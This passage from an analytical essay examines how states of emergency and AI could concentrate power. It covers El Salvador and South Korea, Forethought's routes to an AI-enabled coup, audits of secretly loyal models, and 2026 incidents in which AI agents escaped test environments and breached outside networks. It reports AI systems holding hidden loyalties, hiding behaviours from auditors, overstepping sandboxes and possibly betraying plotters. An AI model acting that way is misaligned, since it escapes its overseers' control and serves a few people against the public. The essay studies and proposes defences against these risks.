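The emergency was therefore one part of a mostly gradual route. Bukele did not need it to replace the judges or, formally, to change the constitution. It allowed mass arrests that made him more popular, and his popularity gave his party the seats to change the constitution. It also let the police detain critics with little proof, whether or not they used it for that purpose in a particular case.

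It is too early to say whether Bukele's control is entrenched, because his willingness to accept defeat won't be tested as long as he would win a fair election. The Assembly could let the emergency lapse in any month, and voters could elect a different Assembly. But El Salvador no longer has an independent constitutional court that could stop him if he rejected the result.

### How often emergencies damage democracies

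The best-known estimate of the danger that emergency rule poses to democracy comes from *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), in which the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They measured democratic decline with data from V-Dem, a research project that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries, and matched it to two sources on declared emergencies. The V-Dem data contained 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down, according to their Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

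After allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A revised version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), raised the estimate to 75%. Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a hypothetical 4% chance of starting to decline in a normal year, a 75% increase would make it 7%, so decline would still be unlikely. But when a serious decline did coincide with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

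The estimate does not prove that emergencies cause democratic decline. A war or a wave of terrorism can damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may also be more likely to declare one. Controlling for wealth and inequality cannot remove either problem. Lührmann and Rooney recognise this in their title, which compares an emergency to a fever, because a fever is a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

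The effect of an emergency is easier to see in some cases, such as Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Erdoğan had been gathering power for years, but he could hardly have done all this so quickly through ordinary legislation.

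The type of crisis also seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic events caused by people, but not with those declared over natural disasters. An emergency over an AI incident would probably belong to the first group. The association doesn't show that the declarations caused the decline, because riots and terrorism can hurt a democracy in ways that an earthquake does not, and they leave leaders more choice about whether to declare an emergency.

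Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. South Korea met both conditions in 2024. El Salvador no longer had an independent high court, and its opposition was too small to investigate much.

Most emergencies do not end in the collapse of a democracy. About 90% of constitutions provide for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries very quickly regained their earlier standards of civil liberties and institutional quality. The 850 include emergencies in dictatorships, so dividing Lührmann and Rooney's 54 declines by that number would not give an accurate rate of democratic decline, but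 emergencies are clearly much more common than breakdowns.

The Israel Democracy Institute studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, and concluded that emergencies speed up democratic decline that is already under way. It chose countries where democracy had already weakened, so its cases can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often they abuse them. Hungary's government, for example, has used emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine to take powers that had little to do with any of them. The institute dates South Korea's decline to 2013, when presidents began to rely more on decrees. Yoon's attempt was therefore less sudden than it seemed to many people abroad.

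### The same night with loyal AI systems

Yoon failed partly because people he depended on would not do what he wanted. If some of them had been AI systems loyal only to him, they might have complied. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one way a president might get such systems. During a confrontation with a rival country, the military rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict.

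Loyal AI systems would have made little difference at the cabinet meeting, because Yoon ignored his ministers' objections and was delayed only by the wait for a quorum.

A loyal AI system in Colonel Kim's place would have cleared the helicopters immediately, and the special forces could have landed shortly after 11 p.m., before many members had reached the chamber. That might have prevented the vote, even with only human soldiers on board. Such a system would also have required much less advanced technology than a robot army, since approving a flight is a narrow task. But automation alone would not have been enough, because software that applied the normal rules would also have rejected a flight whose purpose nobody would state.

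The police who reopened the gates were also worried about the law, so a system that put the law first might have reopened them too. After 11:37 the police obeyed their orders, but members still got over the fence. Loyal drones could have watched the whole fence and alerted guards to each climber. They would not have looked away out of sympathy or because they were unsure who would be in charge the next morning.

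Inside the building, Yoon would have needed machines that could break through a barricade and carry struggling people out of a room, which is the hardest of that night's tasks to automate. Armed drones could have threatened the legislators more easily, but a president willing to kill them on live television would have been attempting something much bloodier than Yoon seems to have planned.

Hong refused to help find the politicians on the arrest list, but his help would have been easier to replace. An AI system with access to telephone records and street cameras could have tracked them, although somebody would still have had to make the arrests.

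Loyal forces would have mattered again after the vote. Commanders treated the vote as binding, partly because each could see others giving up, and so it ended martial law. Yoon waited more than three hours before he gave in. If his forces had ignored the Assembly, he could have stayed in power that night and tried to arrest its members in the morning. Loyal machines could also have guarded his residence in January, and they would not have stood aside, as his human guards did, when the investigators came back.

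The lawmakers who climbed the fence, the staff with fire extinguishers and the crowd did not work for Yoon, so he could not have replaced them. But the crowd was effective largely because soldiers did not want to hurt civilians. Without soldiers to persuade, the crowd would have been only a physical obstacle.

The thought experiment assumes that AI systems could do these jobs. Forethought says that the coups it studies require capabilities far beyond today's, though this applies less to airspace control and phone tracking. The thought experiment also assumes that the government had deployed the systems widely and that they would obey the president over the law. Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, because military and government systems would face a lot of scrutiny. Someone would have to build in the loyalty or leave the conflict between law and orders unresolved, and testers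 would have to miss or accept the problem.

It is also doubtful that everyone else would have behaved the same way, as this scenario assumes. If the opposition had known that the president had such forces, it might have opposed their purchase or changed the martial law rules in advance. Yoon might also have planned better with AI advice, or hesitated for fear that the systems would fail. Stopping the vote would not have made him secure, because he would still have faced strikes, falling markets and anger from the United States, South Korea's ally. The systems that replaced his soldiers could not have run the economy unless they were far more capable.

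Such an experiment would change less in El Salvador, where the judges who might have stopped Bukele were gone, the Assembly voted with him, and soldiers and police made the arrests. AI would be more useful to him for routine work, such as going through the communications his government may already intercept.

### When the preparations became visible

South Koreans could see some of Yoon's preparations months in advance, but they could not see the ones that would have revealed his purpose.

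| Step | When it happened | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon discusses emergency powers with security chiefs | From March 2024, according to prosecutors | December 27, 2024, when prosecutors charged the former defence minister |
| Yoon nominates Kim Yong-hyun, his security chief and a fellow alumnus of his high school, as defence minister | August 12, 2024 | The same day |
| The military flies drones over Pyongyang | October 2024 | October 11, 2024, when North Korea complained; prosecutors charged Yoon over the motive in November 2025 |
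| A former intelligence commander and serving officers meet in a hamburger restaurant to plan the seizure of the election commission | December 1, 2024 | Mid-December 2024 |
| Soldiers and police move in | December 3, 2024, from about 10:30 p.m. | At once, much of it on live video |

Some people read the early signs correctly. In August 2024 the opposition politician Kim Min-seok claimed that the government was preparing martial law, citing the choice of Kim Yong-hyun as defence minister. The presidential office dismissed the claim, and many commentators called it a conspiracy theory. At his confirmation hearing on September 2, Kim Yong-hyun asked who would accept martial law and whether the army would obey it. The appointment was weak evidence by itself, since presidents often give security posts to people they trust.

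In El Salvador, by contrast, almost every step was public on the day it happened: the dismissal of the judges, the ruling on re-election, the emergency and each renewal, and the constitutional changes of 2025. The main exception was the government's dealings with the gangs, which the news site El Faro first reported in September 2020. Salvadorans could see what Bukele was doing, but most of them approved of it, and his opponents had too few seats in the Assembly to stop him.

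## A coup carried out with automated forces

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of a state by a few people who use AI systems in place of the human supporters that earlier plotters needed. No such coup has ever happened. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the fullest argument that one could, in a report published by Forethought in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They argue that established democracies have rarely had military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader with automated forces would not have to overcome that loyalty.

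### Why soldiers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines why some coups succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. By his count, cited in a Lawfare review, most of the world's countries had at least one attempt in that period, including 80% of those in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia.

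Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, which is usually the one that most of them join. Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that the rest of the army has already joined the coup. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

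In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains how the theory accounts for two familiar features of coups. Plotters rush to capture radio stations because they need to control what the army believes. Few people die, because officers do not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fight their own comrades. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh also borrows from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A broadcast can create common knowledge better than private messages can, because each officer who hears it can assume that the others heard it.

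An officer's decision to join a coup depends strongly on whether he expects it to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that he gains 1 if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses 4 if he joins one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. If he thinks the chance of success is p, joining is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so he joins only if p is above 80%. Otherwise he stays out, even if he would be glad to see the government fall. Plotters can lower the threshold by threatening people who stay out. If the officer expects to lose 3 for sitting out a successful coup, he joins at anything above 50%.

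His estimate of p depends on what he expects his colleagues to do. Suppose there are ten commanders with equal forces, and the coup succeeds if six of them join. An officer who joins needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If he thinks each of them is 50% likely to join, the coup has a 50% chance and he stays out. If he thinks each is 70% likely to join, it has a 90% chance and he joins. One convincing broadcast could therefore turn a coup that nobody joins into one that everybody joins, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. The calculation treats the officers' decisions as independent, but real officers watch one another, which makes sudden swings even more likely.

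Rabinowitz doubts that expectations explain as much as Singh claims. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but the coup still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the message for a while, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. She suspects that plotters can send a persuasive message only when the army or the public already sees the regime as illegitimate. If she is right, some officers resist on principle whatever the odds, and the payoffs in the example don't account for them. Automation would matter under either view, because a plotter would no longer need to change officers' expectations or principles.

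### With machines in place of officers

Suppose machines that are certain to obey the plotter make up three of the ten forces. An officer who joins brings the total to four, so the coup needs only two of the remaining six officers. If he thinks each of them is 50% likely to join, the coup's chance of success is 89% instead of 50%, so he joins. With six automated forces, the plotter would not need any officers. Automation could therefore make a coup easier long before machines outnumber soldiers. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion from past coups, which have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening.

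The same machines could also make a coup harder. If the three automated forces reliably refused to take part, the plotter would need six of the seven officers, and our officer would put the chance of success at 11%. The danger in the example comes from whom the machines obey. Replacing soldiers with machines that obey the law could make a country safer.

Fewer human participants would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If each plotter has a 2% chance of leaking, again an invented figure, a plot of 50 people has a 36% chance of staying secret (0.98^50), and a plot of five has about a 90% chance. The real numbers could be quite different, because this assumes that people leak independently and that plotters do not choose their partners well. A smaller plot also gives journalists and intelligence services fewer people to notice, so the public might get less warning.

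AI systems could also expose a coup plot. Forethought recommends that developers make them alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Fifty copies of one model would be a weaker safeguard than fifty officers, though, because copies tend to react in the same way. If one copy would keep quiet about a plot, the others probably would too, whereas officers vary, and a single honest one could report it.

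Automated forces would lack officers' reluctance to fire on their comrades. A coup that met resistance might therefore be bloodier than most past coups, and the threat of bloodshed would be less likely to stop it.

Forethought also imagines a coup that needs no automated weapons. In its scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. A group of senior officers hacks the adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the army supports the coup and the matter is settled. The adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station in Singh's account of "making a fact". It might be more persuasive than a radio station, because officers would have learned to trust it in their daily work and would see no soldiers in a studio to suggest it had been captured.

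### Four ways to gain command

Forethought bases its argument on three risk factors: singular loyalty to a leader, secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. All three can arise without anyone planning a coup at the start. A president or chief executive has ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and often the authority to demand them. An executive could ask for unmonitored access to the best models because the safeguards slow him down. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees need such access, so only a few senior people may keep it.

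The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive could tell openly obedient systems inside his company to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those secretly loyal systems could deliberately do worse work for everyone else, so only he would have access to their full abilities, even if thousands of people used them. A head of state with exclusive access to an AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

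Forethought describes four ways in which these conditions could put military force in the hands of a few people.

| Route | How a few people gain command | What has to be true first | Main safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The systems openly obey one leader, even when his orders are illegal | The military has deployed many fully autonomous systems | Divide control among officers, or require several people to approve orders |
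| Secret loyalty | The systems obey a hidden master outside the chain of command | The same, and testers have missed the loyalty | Audit the models and buy from several independent suppliers |
| Hacking | An intruder seizes some systems and disables others | The same, and the intruder is far better at hacking than the defenders | Use the strongest AI to secure military systems before others can attack them |
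| Secret build-up | A leader or company builds its own force | AI can design and make weapons with few human workers | Oversee weapons research and any factory that could switch to making weapons |

The flawed command structure is the simplest route, because nobody has to deceive anyone or break into a system. According to Forethought, militaries in 2025 designed their AI systems only to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for keeping them within the law. That arrangement is reasonable while there is an operator. If the military later removes the operator and keeps the same design, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. A government could make that change for efficiency, without intending to remove a check on its own power.

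A secret loyalty could enter military AI systems years before an army buys them. If one generation of AI inside a company is secretly loyal to an executive, he can instruct it to pass the loyalty on to the next, and so on until the company's systems help to design weapons. Thorough testing when the army buys the systems might then come too late, because they could try hard to pass the tests.

A coup by hacking seems more plausible if most of an army's systems share the same software, because a small number of flaws could then affect most of the force. Forethought argues that this could happen if one company's AI were much better at military research than anyone else's, since that AI might design most of the army's systems and reuse software in them. If the army had many different systems, hacking would seem implausible because an attacker would have to break into enough of them at once.

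The secret build-up is the most speculative route, but the only one that does not depend on the military automating first. Private armies have always been slow to build and hard to hide, and Forethought expects automated research and factories to remove both obstacles. It imagines a company that already owns a huge workforce of general-purpose robots and uses them to make drones when the government tries to break the company up. Outsiders could see the factories in this scenario and still not know what they were for, so Forethought wants governments to judge a factory by what it could produce.

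### How far automation has gone

Three of the four routes need fully autonomous forces in wide use. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a coup by hacking. Military use of AI has grown since then, mainly in supporting roles. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, mentions frontier models that serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting. A model in such a role is relevant to the hacked-adviser scenario because it can influence what soldiers believe, but it does not give a plotter a force that can act without soldiers.

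Making automated forces obey the existing chain of command would not remove the risk of a coup, because the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and is the person best placed to attempt a self-coup. Forethought suggests giving lower-ranking officers command of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would need the cooperation of officers who could refuse. Alternatively, using a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto it. Forethought also raises the possibility of banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and of adding a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement.

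These safeguards have military drawbacks. A force that needs several signatures may react too slowly in a war, and an enemy could try to capture an off-switch. A government afraid of losing a war would be tempted to do without the safeguards. The ban on use at home would be easier to accept because it would not limit a war abroad, but it would have to define "invader" and "insurgent" clearly enough that a president could not apply those terms to his opponents.

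Automation has gone much further inside AI companies than in armies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published about themselves. At Anthropic, AI systems write more than 90% of the code that enters its codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, they led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of AI activity as potentially harmful, or roughly 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, which is about one in every one or two million of all transcripts.

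People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but such thin human review would also help an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty. He would still have to avoid or control the automated monitors. The research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* estimates that planted loyalties could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the company seems to be getting closer to that point, but an AI that leads a quarter of the work under human supervision does not necessarily match the experts.

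### Whether auditors would find a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that secret loyalties have to be found by technical means because they are designed to escape public scrutiny. Their research agenda cites a case that resembles a secret loyalty. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk owns, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a widely used model can favour one person without telling its users, but it gives little indication of how hard a deliberate, better hidden loyalty would be to find.

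Researchers study that question by planting hidden objectives in models and asking auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams succeeded. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train the model, and did not involve loyalty to a person.

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which produced many varied prompts and collected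 the responses, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less. For the hardest group of 14 models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

A real audit could do better or worse than this test. The auditor was a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more. But each hidden behaviour came from a narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed more diffusely. The auditor also knew that there was something to find, and ten guesses is generous. An auditor of a commercial model would have to decide whether a suspicious answer meant anything.

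In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models with a planted political loyalty. Auditors who questioned the models from outside detected nothing unless they knew who the beneficiary was. Checks of the training data did better.

Auditors might be able to guess whom a secretly loyal AI serves. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if auditors include everyone with access to the training process. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each candidate. This is one reason he thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system has goals that nobody intended. He also points out that a human attacker probably has to tell an AI researcher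 in plain language what he wants, so a company can look for that request in its chat logs. A company that catches the attacker can stop him from trying again, whereas catching one misaligned model does not prevent the next.

Most of these advantages depend on the honesty of whoever keeps the logs and pays the auditors. Forethought worries most about senior executives, who might be able to turn off the logging or deny outsiders access. It therefore wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, the training data, and the code and its change history. It also recommends dividing the work of building a model among separate teams and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that later tampering would show. Even with full access, auditors using weaker AI than the company's might miss a loyalty that the company's systems had designed.

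On present evidence, a clean audit should not be enough to put a model in charge of weapons. In the experiments, auditors often failed to find loyalties that researchers had planted with fairly simple methods. These results do not show that detection is hopeless, because the auditing methods are new and access to training data clearly helps.

### Cautious armies and competing suppliers

Armies have good reason to be cautious about weapons that might be used against them, and generals have a personal interest in not being replaceable. Forethought expects this caution but doubts that it would survive a crisis. If a rival country were automating quickly, the risk of a coup might seem theoretical beside the risk of losing a war. Forethought has no example of an army giving up command safeguards in this way, so this part of its argument is a forecast. Caution also works better against some routes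 than others. An army can reject a weapon with a bad command structure, but it cannot reject one for a hidden loyalty that its tests miss, and it has no say in what a company builds for itself.

Buying AI from several companies would offer some protection against secret loyalties. One person is unlikely to corrupt the models of every leading company, so a second and third model could check the first one's work. Banerjee considers this an important difference from misalignment, where all companies might fail for the same reason. The protection is available now, since three companies have models of nearly equal ability. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually pull far ahead, which would leave nobody able to check its work.

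Even if an army buys weapons from several manufacturers, one company could corrupt the whole force if they all use its AI to design those weapons. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use several AI developers as well as several manufacturers. Using several suppliers does not fix a flawed command structure, however, because they can all build systems that obey the president above the law if the government asks for them.

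### Refusal and its limits

Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup. When Forethought wrote its report, developers' published rules did not specifically address coups, because models were not yet capable enough to be much help with one. Forethought recommended that developers train models to follow the law and to refuse requests to bypass a company's security or insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Governments could write similar conditions into their contracts with developers, so that neither side could change them alone.

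Refusal works best when a request is plainly illegal, and a skilled plotter would avoid making one. Many steps towards a coup look like legitimate work, such as lobbying, which is legal, or searching for flaws in software, which defenders must do to repair them. A plot may not be visible in a single conversation, so Forethought wants companies to keep records and review patterns of use over many sessions. Some people might also have access to versions without safeguards, which companies already make for their own staff.

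The hardest case is a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. Forethought considers three ways to settle what a military AI should do and finds a danger in each. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give them power over the armed forces. It could defer to a court or committee, but that body could then stage a coup, whereas people do not obey a court that suddenly claims to run the country. Or it could interpret the text for itself, but someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought favours testing systems on very many disputed cases before deployment, and admits that testers will not think of them all.

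Soldiers can also be uncertain about the law, but they don't all respond the same way, which gives some protection. In Seoul in 2024, some obeyed, some delayed and some refused, so no single mistake about the law decided the outcome. If thousands of machines run the same model, they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Using several models with different rules would restore some of the variety, although a general would probably see that variety as a defect.

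A leader who wanted power could also try to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would take an easy chance to seize power would not spend years creating one. A safeguard that imposes little burden and has an obvious purpose is hard to remove without explaining why. This argument is plausible for executives and officials who gain too much power without planning to, but less so for a determined leader whose party controls the legislature.

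### Whether the AI would hand over power

Forethought accepts that AI systems able to seize a state for somebody might also keep it for themselves. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, and the systems might then overthrow its leader. The public would have lost control of the country in either case, so the risk of betrayal protects people only if it deters plotters.

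If tests cannot reliably show whether a system is secretly loyal to someone else, a plotter, like an auditor, cannot be sure whom it serves, and this might discourage a careful plotter. Training can also produce something other than what he wanted. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. He doubts that such side effects will stop plotters, however, because planted loyalties have so far worked much as their makers intended.

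Better tests of loyalty would therefore help both sides. Banerjee notes that an attacker will want to check whether he has succeeded, and that defenders might discover the same check. Until such tests exist, a cautious executive with a comfortable position has a reason to wait, but a president who expects to lose office and go to prison has much less to lose by trusting the machines.

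## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the case for one national AI project

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside computer networks. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models breached three other organisations. Both companies had been running cybersecurity tests that should have stayed inside closed environments.

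Such a shock could open a crisis route to power, because a government that wanted exceptional control over AI could now point to a real danger. But by early December, nobody in the United States had gained a major new legal power from the incidents.

### Powers the government had before the incidents

Officials in Washington had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their strongest models for government tests. Agencies would get access for up to 30 days before a company's other early users did, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, sets the classified threshold that determines which models qualify.

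Participating companies also choose their early users together with the government, and Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for the choice. This gives officials some influence over who gets early access to a powerful model. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use that influence against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

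A company can avoid all this by not taking part. An early draft of the order would reportedly have made the tests mandatory, but the version Trump signed has a clause against using it to create compulsory licensing, quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. He had postponed signing in May because he feared the order would get in the way of the American lead over China.

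Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a binding power. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive that suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Export controls are laws that restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

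According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials apparently believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said other public models could do the same thing.

Officials had taken away a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people used. They did it in one evening, without declaring an emergency or asking Congress. Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 by November, so it did not lose its public business for good. The directive came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it could not have been a response.

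### The responses from July to December

The companies acted first. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. No law required either pause, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Both inquiries rely on powers that Congress and the FTC already had.

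On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

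Trump also ordered agencies that day to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The Pentagon renamed its AI office accordingly on November 13. Existing programs continued unchanged, and Marine Corps guidance on the new term kept the same rules on privacy, security and responsible use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to study the risks and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which puts the deadline at about February 1, 2027. It is also supposed to examine how agencies could use their existing authority to respond better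 to AI incidents. El Cronista found nothing that gives it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

The Force's membership matters more than its formal powers. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The FTC is investigating companies in the industry that the Force will consult. Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president, but a chairman who also sits on a White House body may find it harder to pursue a case the president dislikes.

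The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six aims, including organising criminal and civil cases, recommending priorities and advising on legislation. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. Senior officials could use this early notice to speed up or slow down a case against an AI company. They already supervised federal prosecutors, so the memorandum mainly makes an existing power easier to use.

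| Measure | Who gained which power | Legal basis | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, June 2 | Agencies may test models that companies volunteer, and help choose early users | Executive order | When a president revokes it |
| Directive on two Anthropic models, June 12 | The government cut off foreign nationals' access | Export controls | When the government lifts it |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Nobody | The company's own decision | When OpenAI decides |
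| Senate and FTC inquiries | Nobody gained a new power | Existing powers to investigate | When the investigators finish |
| White House accord, September 29 | Nobody gained a power they can enforce | Voluntary agreement | A company can stop complying at any time |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | Clayton coordinates agencies and makes recommendations | The president's authority over the executive branch | Report due after 120 days; the president decides how long the Force lasts |
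| Justice Department task force, October 13 | Senior officials can ask for early notice of AI cases | Internal memorandum | When the department ends it |

Congress passed none of these measures, although it had stronger proposals in front of it. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The pause would therefore have no fixed end date.

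On November 30 several AI companies themselves asked for binding limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model can help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days under its own rule, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. These appeals had produced no binding rules by early December, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

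### Why so little power changed hands

The simplest explanation is that President Trump did not want more power over AI. He ruled out federal regulation even after industry leaders asked for it. Yoon and Bukele, by contrast, wanted exceptional powers. The 2026 incidents therefore test whether an AI crisis leads a reluctant government to take more power. A president looking for a pretext might have done much more with the same break-ins. A worse incident, such as a long blackout or many deaths, might also have overcome Trump's reluctance.

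Critics of regulation also worried about concentrated power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would create rules that large companies could afford to follow but start-ups could not. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would be able to switch it off.

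The June directive partly supports Le Pogam's objection, since officials stopped a product without publicly justifying the decision. But it also weakens the case for leaving the law alone, because the government already has that power. Depending on how it was drafted, a new statute could restrain officials more than the present rules do by requiring written reasons, a time limit and a quick hearing in court. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws. Keeping those laws would at least prevent one federal agency from becoming the only regulator.

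Some power did shift inside the companies. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. If the companies keep using these models themselves, their caution will give them a mild form of exclusive access.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This had the opposite effect, because it gave competitors time to catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

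### Proposals for one national project

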